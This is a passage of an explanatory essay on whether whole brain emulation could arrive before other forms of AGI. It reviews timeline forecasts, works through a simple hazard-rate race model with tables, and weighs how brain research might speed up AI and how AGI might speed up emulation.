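Emulation therefore has at most a 15 per cent chance of coming before every other kind of AI, because a system designed without drawing on the brain could arrive before both. If there were an independent 50 per cent chance of that, emulation would have a 7.5 per cent chance of being first.

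According to the report itself, the organisers' method of collecting the estimates had many shortcomings. The estimates also came from one group, convened by an institute that already worried about the risks of AI. The participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, mainly because this would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. Their estimates are therefore better evidence of how some people concerned with AI safety reasoned in 2011 than of what neuroscientists or AI researchers believed. They also predate modern language models, which have made AI that owes little to the brain a much stronger competitor to emulation.

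### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI have moved earlier since then, but they differ by decades and often refer to different kinds of machine. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed them for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.

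Prediction markets and models based on computing power reportedly now give central dates for human-level AI in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the median forecasts for all tasks (2047) and all jobs (2116) partly by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the researchers who ran the survey had told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could also do every job, so the two dates should be close. People seem to give later dates when they picture whole occupations than when they picture tasks, so each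 median depends partly on how the question was worded.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then, rather than 50 per cent.

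As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the website Metaculus had given a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count, a system must convince judges in a two-hour conversation that it is human, assemble a complicated model car, and score well on tests of knowledge and programming. A question with easier criteria, about "weakly general AI", had a median of August 2028.

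Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, markets and computing models. This agreement is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look. Forecasters on Metaculus can read the computing models, and survey respondents, forecasters and modellers have all seen the same language models improve.

A fair comparison of routes would use the same definition of human-level AI for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No living person meets that standard, so a perfect emulation of one person wouldn't either. If a forecaster compares the institute's date for AGI with a date for emulating an ordinary person's brain, emulation will look better than it should because it has a lower standard to meet.

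### A race with one unknown number

Suppose that emulation cannot arrive before 2045, roughly the earliest date that the cost-based forecasts support. Suppose also that, starting in 2026, other human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. Statisticians call this yearly rate a hazard, h. The chance that no other human-level AI has arrived by 2045 is

e^(−19h).

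Emulation can come first only if this happens, so its chance of coming first is at most e^(−19h). The chance would equal that limit only if emulation arrived at the start of 2045.

For a more realistic figure, suppose that from 2045 emulation also has a constant yearly rate of arriving, g. The chance that emulation comes first is then

e^(−19h) × g / (g + h).

The first part is the chance that the race is still open in 2045, and the second is emulation's chance of winning if it is still open then. In the table, g is 0.036, which puts the median date for emulation at 2064, as in Sandberg's simulation. The values of h are illustrative because nobody has measured h.

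| Hazard h | Median date for other AI | Upper limit on emulation coming first | With a median emulation date of 2064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2061 | 68 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 0.05 | 2040 | 39 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 0.10 | 2033 | 15 per cent | 4 per cent |

Even with the lowest hazard, emulation is slightly more likely to lose than to win if we allow for the time it may take after 2045. The last column still overstates emulation's chances, because Sandberg's median leaves out the runs in which emulation never became affordable.

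The same formula shows what present forecasts imply if we treat each as a constant hazard from 2026.

| Forecast | Date used | Equivalent h | Chance of no such AI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 50 per cent by 2032 | 0.116 | 11 per cent |
| AI researchers, every task | 50 per cent by 2047 | 0.033 | 53 per cent |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 40 per cent by 2050 | 0.021 | 67 per cent |
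| AI researchers, every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 | 0.008 | 86 per cent |

These figures are upper limits on emulation's chance of coming first. The definitions inflate the lower three, because an AI that can do what an ordinary person can would probably arrive before one that outperforms people at everything.

Uncertainty about h helps emulation somewhat. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.02 and 0.10 equally likely. The average of the two upper limits is

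(68 + 15) / 2 ≈ 42 per cent,

whereas using the average hazard, 0.06, gives only 32 per cent. The difference comes from the possibility that AI turns out to be hard. If 2045 arrives without human-level AI, this forecaster should be about 82 per cent sure that the lower hazard was the right one. Someone who thinks emulation will win is therefore mostly imagining a future in which other AI has stalled.

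Assuming a constant hazard is also crude. If trained networks keep improving at their recent pace, the hazard could be high for the next ten years. If they still match humans at very few tasks by then, it might fall sharply. The formula can allow for this by summing the yearly hazards. For example, ten years at 0.10 and nine at 0.02 add up to 1.18, which gives a chance of e^(−1.18), or 31 per cent, that trained networks have not reached human level after 19 years.

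### Why Hanson still favours emulation

AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* says that researchers tend not to expect the first AGI to be an emulation, but that Hanson, as of 2024, expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. He guessed that emulation technology would be available within a century.

The race model makes Hanson's position easier to understand. At the more optimistic end, he estimated that his own subfield had another 180 years of work left. Taking that as the median wait gives a hazard of about 0.004 a year. The chance that no other route reaches human-level AI is then 93 per cent by 2045 and still 68 per cent after a hundred years. Hanson can expect emulation to come first because he has expected the other routes to be so slow. Language models are therefore a more serious challenge to his view than any setback in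 brain scanning.

The word "cheap" also matters in Hanson's prediction. An emulation that costs thousands of dollars for an hour of thought might be the first human-level AI without being cheap. An expensive AGI built by training a network could also arrive before emulation without contradicting the prediction.

Some people who expect AGI soon have considered trying to change which route comes first. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), which Sandberg co-hosted, discussed whether researchers could speed up emulation or brain-computer interfaces enough to reduce the risk from unaligned AGI. The hope was that software derived from human brains would share human values.

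In the race model, emulation would have to be ready by 2040 to have even a 50 per cent chance of beating other AI if h is 0.05, and by 2033 if h is 0.10. Moving the earliest date for emulation from 2045 to 2035 would raise the upper limit on its chance of coming first from 39 to 64 per cent at h = 0.05. But the research that speeds up emulation might also speed up other AI, which would reduce this gain.

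### Parts of a brain before the whole

Bostrom shares Yudkowsky's expectation that brain modellers would find a short cut. He worries that a push for emulation would instead produce brain-inspired AI, which he considers the least safe of the main routes to AI. It could be messier than AI designed from scratch and might lack safeguards found in human brains, such as compassion.

Recent critics of emulation research have made this argument in more detail. An emulation requires models of many kinds of cells, in many regions, over periods from milliseconds to years. Some of these are much easier to study than others, and researchers will have a rough model of each before an accurate one. They will therefore be able to imitate parts of the brain long before a whole person. AI developers can use any part that makes a machine more capable and ignore the rest.

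This wouldn't happen if the useful results all came at the end, as they would if a team spent 95 per cent of its time building a scanner, then switched it on and got all the data it needed at once. But the worm, fish, fly and mouse projects have already published partial results. A secret project could keep its discoveries to itself, though it might have to do so for decades while employing many scientists.

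Filling gaps with trained networks makes the problem worse. A team that cannot measure how certain neurons change during learning could instead train an artificial rule that lets the model learn efficiently. The model might behave much like the original person for half a minute and then gradually diverge, because it would learn in a way that no human does. It would be a poor copy of that person, but an AI company might want the artificial rule very much.

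Byrnes thinks brain-inspired AI needs far less than a full understanding of the brain, because the cortex's learning algorithm would be enough to build a capable machine. He describes the parts of the brain responsible for innate drives as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, and estimates that neuroscientists carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. An AI that writes software doesn't need these groups, but a faithful emulation of a person needs all of them to work, because someone who lost her fear, hunger or loneliness would no longer behave like herself.

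Byrnes supports mapping the brain's wiring, because he doesn't think all emulation research brings AI closer. Many small studies have already examined the typical circuits of the cortex, so he expects a large map to teach AI developers little more. He does expect it to help safety researchers find the circuits behind drives such as compassion. He thinks the danger comes from working out how the cortex learns, so he would judge each project by what it could reveal about that.

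Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, uses much the same connection to argue for the research. It suggests that if running AI at a much larger scale proves too expensive, progress towards AGI may depend on new insights, which may have to come from the human brain. It therefore considers emulation research a sensible hedge for the coming decade. But if AGI does need those insights, AI developers could use them as soon as anyone published them, without waiting for a complete emulation.

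In the race model, spillover means that the hazard rises as brain research advances. Suppose h is 0.05 until 2035, when partial models of the brain start to help AI developers, and 0.10 after that. The chance that no other human-level AI arrives by 2045 is

e^(−(9 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.10)) = e^(−1.45) ≈ 23 per cent,

compared with 39 per cent without spillover. The median date for other AI moves only from 2040 to 2037. Even a modest effect on the date therefore takes away a large part of emulation's chance of winning, because the additional risk comes in the years just before emulation could be ready.

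Doubling the hazard is probably too pessimistic if the future resembles the recent past. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Spending that sum on emulation would then bring AGI closer by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

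Proportionally, $10 billion would bring it closer by about two and a half months. But this is an average, and researchers wouldn't discover a missing principle at a steady rate. If trained networks stall for lack of such a principle, neuroscience could contribute almost nothing for twenty years and then save AI developers a decade. Emulation is also most likely to win if trained networks have stalled, so spillover would be most damaging in the situation emulation's supporters are counting on.

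### What a model of a neuron teaches

Hanson doubts that partial emulations would reveal so much. He argues that models of the brain's low-level parts may teach people little about its architecture, meaning how those parts are organised to produce thought. The simulated 6502 chip is good evidence for this, because researchers who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to complete data on its transistors still didn't discover how it worked.

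A reader of the 2011 workshop's report raised a similar objection. He accepted that researchers would be able to emulate neurons before whole brains, but thought getting from neurons to brain-inspired AI might be about as hard as getting from transistors to ordinary AI. Another reader replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, whereas nobody has adapted transistors for it, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect neurons. Some brain subsystems are also simpler than others, so people should be able to simulate those first.

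The comparison with a chip is also limited because synapses change with experience. A transistor in the 6502 always behaves the same way, and everything interesting about the processor comes from how its transistors are connected. If the brain's power comes largely from the rules by which synapses change, a low-level model of one synapse could contain much of what an AI developer needs. An emulation team would have to discover those rules for its copy of a brain to learn.

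The expected spillover therefore depends on which features of the brain are useful for AI. If the dominant feature is the large-scale wiring, a team could model every kind of neuron and still give AI developers little until late in the project. The hazard would then stay near 0.05, and the upper limit for emulation would stay at 39 per cent. If a small set of learning rules matters most, AI developers could benefit as soon as the team had measured those rules in a mouse. Researchers could test the second possibility by putting a learning rule measured in animals into an artificial network and checking whether the network learns from fewer examples than the best existing methods need.

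Hanson's argument also helps brain-inspired AI's other competitors. If modelling a brain's parts teaches people little about intelligence, emulation can't give AI developers a principle they are missing, but it can't slow them down either. A trained network that needs no help from neuroscience would reach human level on the same date whether or not such modelling taught people much about intelligence.

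### Emulation after AGI

If AGI arrives first, it could also speed up emulation by designing microscopes, correcting wiring maps and planning experiments. Emulation might then come much sooner than forecasts based on human work suggest. The 2026 memo estimates that emulation could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not within several months.

It bases this view on which steps would still take time if thinking took almost none. The first step in its schedule is to work out the rules that govern how neurons respond and change. New neurons must mature in a dish for one to three months before experiments can begin. If simulations could replace most of the experiments, two batches of neurons might be enough, one to derive the rules and one to check them. Otherwise the team would need three or four.

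| Step after AGI arrives | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain and building the emulation | 2–4 months |

If the steps came one after another, they would take 7 to 20 months. This is shorter than the "several years" in the memo's summary, and the memo elsewhere gives about a year as a minimum. The longer estimate is easier to defend because the table leaves little room for failures, such as a scan that misses an important protein. Problems with long-term memory would also take a long time to appear, so nobody could be sure that a copy that seemed normal for a week would still be the same person after a year.

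The equipment is another obstacle. By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet. Finishing in four months would take 48,000, and finishing in two would take 96,000. Factories now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. An AGI could design the new ones quickly, and a government or company could start building them while the neuron experiments were under way, but the supply of lasers, cameras and lenses would still have to grow.

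The memo also assumes that superintelligent AI would soon be available to remove every obstacle that isn't physical. The respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey were more cautious. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years. The highly cited researchers gave 5 and 50 per cent. If they were right, the first AGI would be more like a large additional workforce of scientists than a superintelligence, and emulation would take longer. But those answers are more than a decade old, and the respondents had not seen AI systems help develop their successors.

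This dependence does not affect which route wins, since AGI has already arrived by then, but it can move the date of emulation a great deal. Suppose that emulation follows AGI by five years, and that without AGI it still couldn't arrive before 2045. For emulation to exist by 2045, AGI would have to arrive by 2040. The chance of that is

1 − e^(−14h),

or 24 per cent at h = 0.02, 50 per cent at h = 0.05 and 75 per cent at h = 0.10. A high hazard therefore makes emulation less likely to come first and more likely to come early. Someone who predicts emulation in 2038 may be more pessimistic about its chance of winning than someone who predicts it in 2060.

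AGI could also delay emulation. An AI that did most cognitive work cheaply would remove much of the commercial reason to copy people, and according to the memo, emulations would probably cost far more to run than AI systems with similar abilities. Companies might then use their AI scientists and microscopes for something else. People who wanted to preserve themselves or a dying relative would still have a reason to pay for emulation, but they would have to compete with other users for the same equipment.
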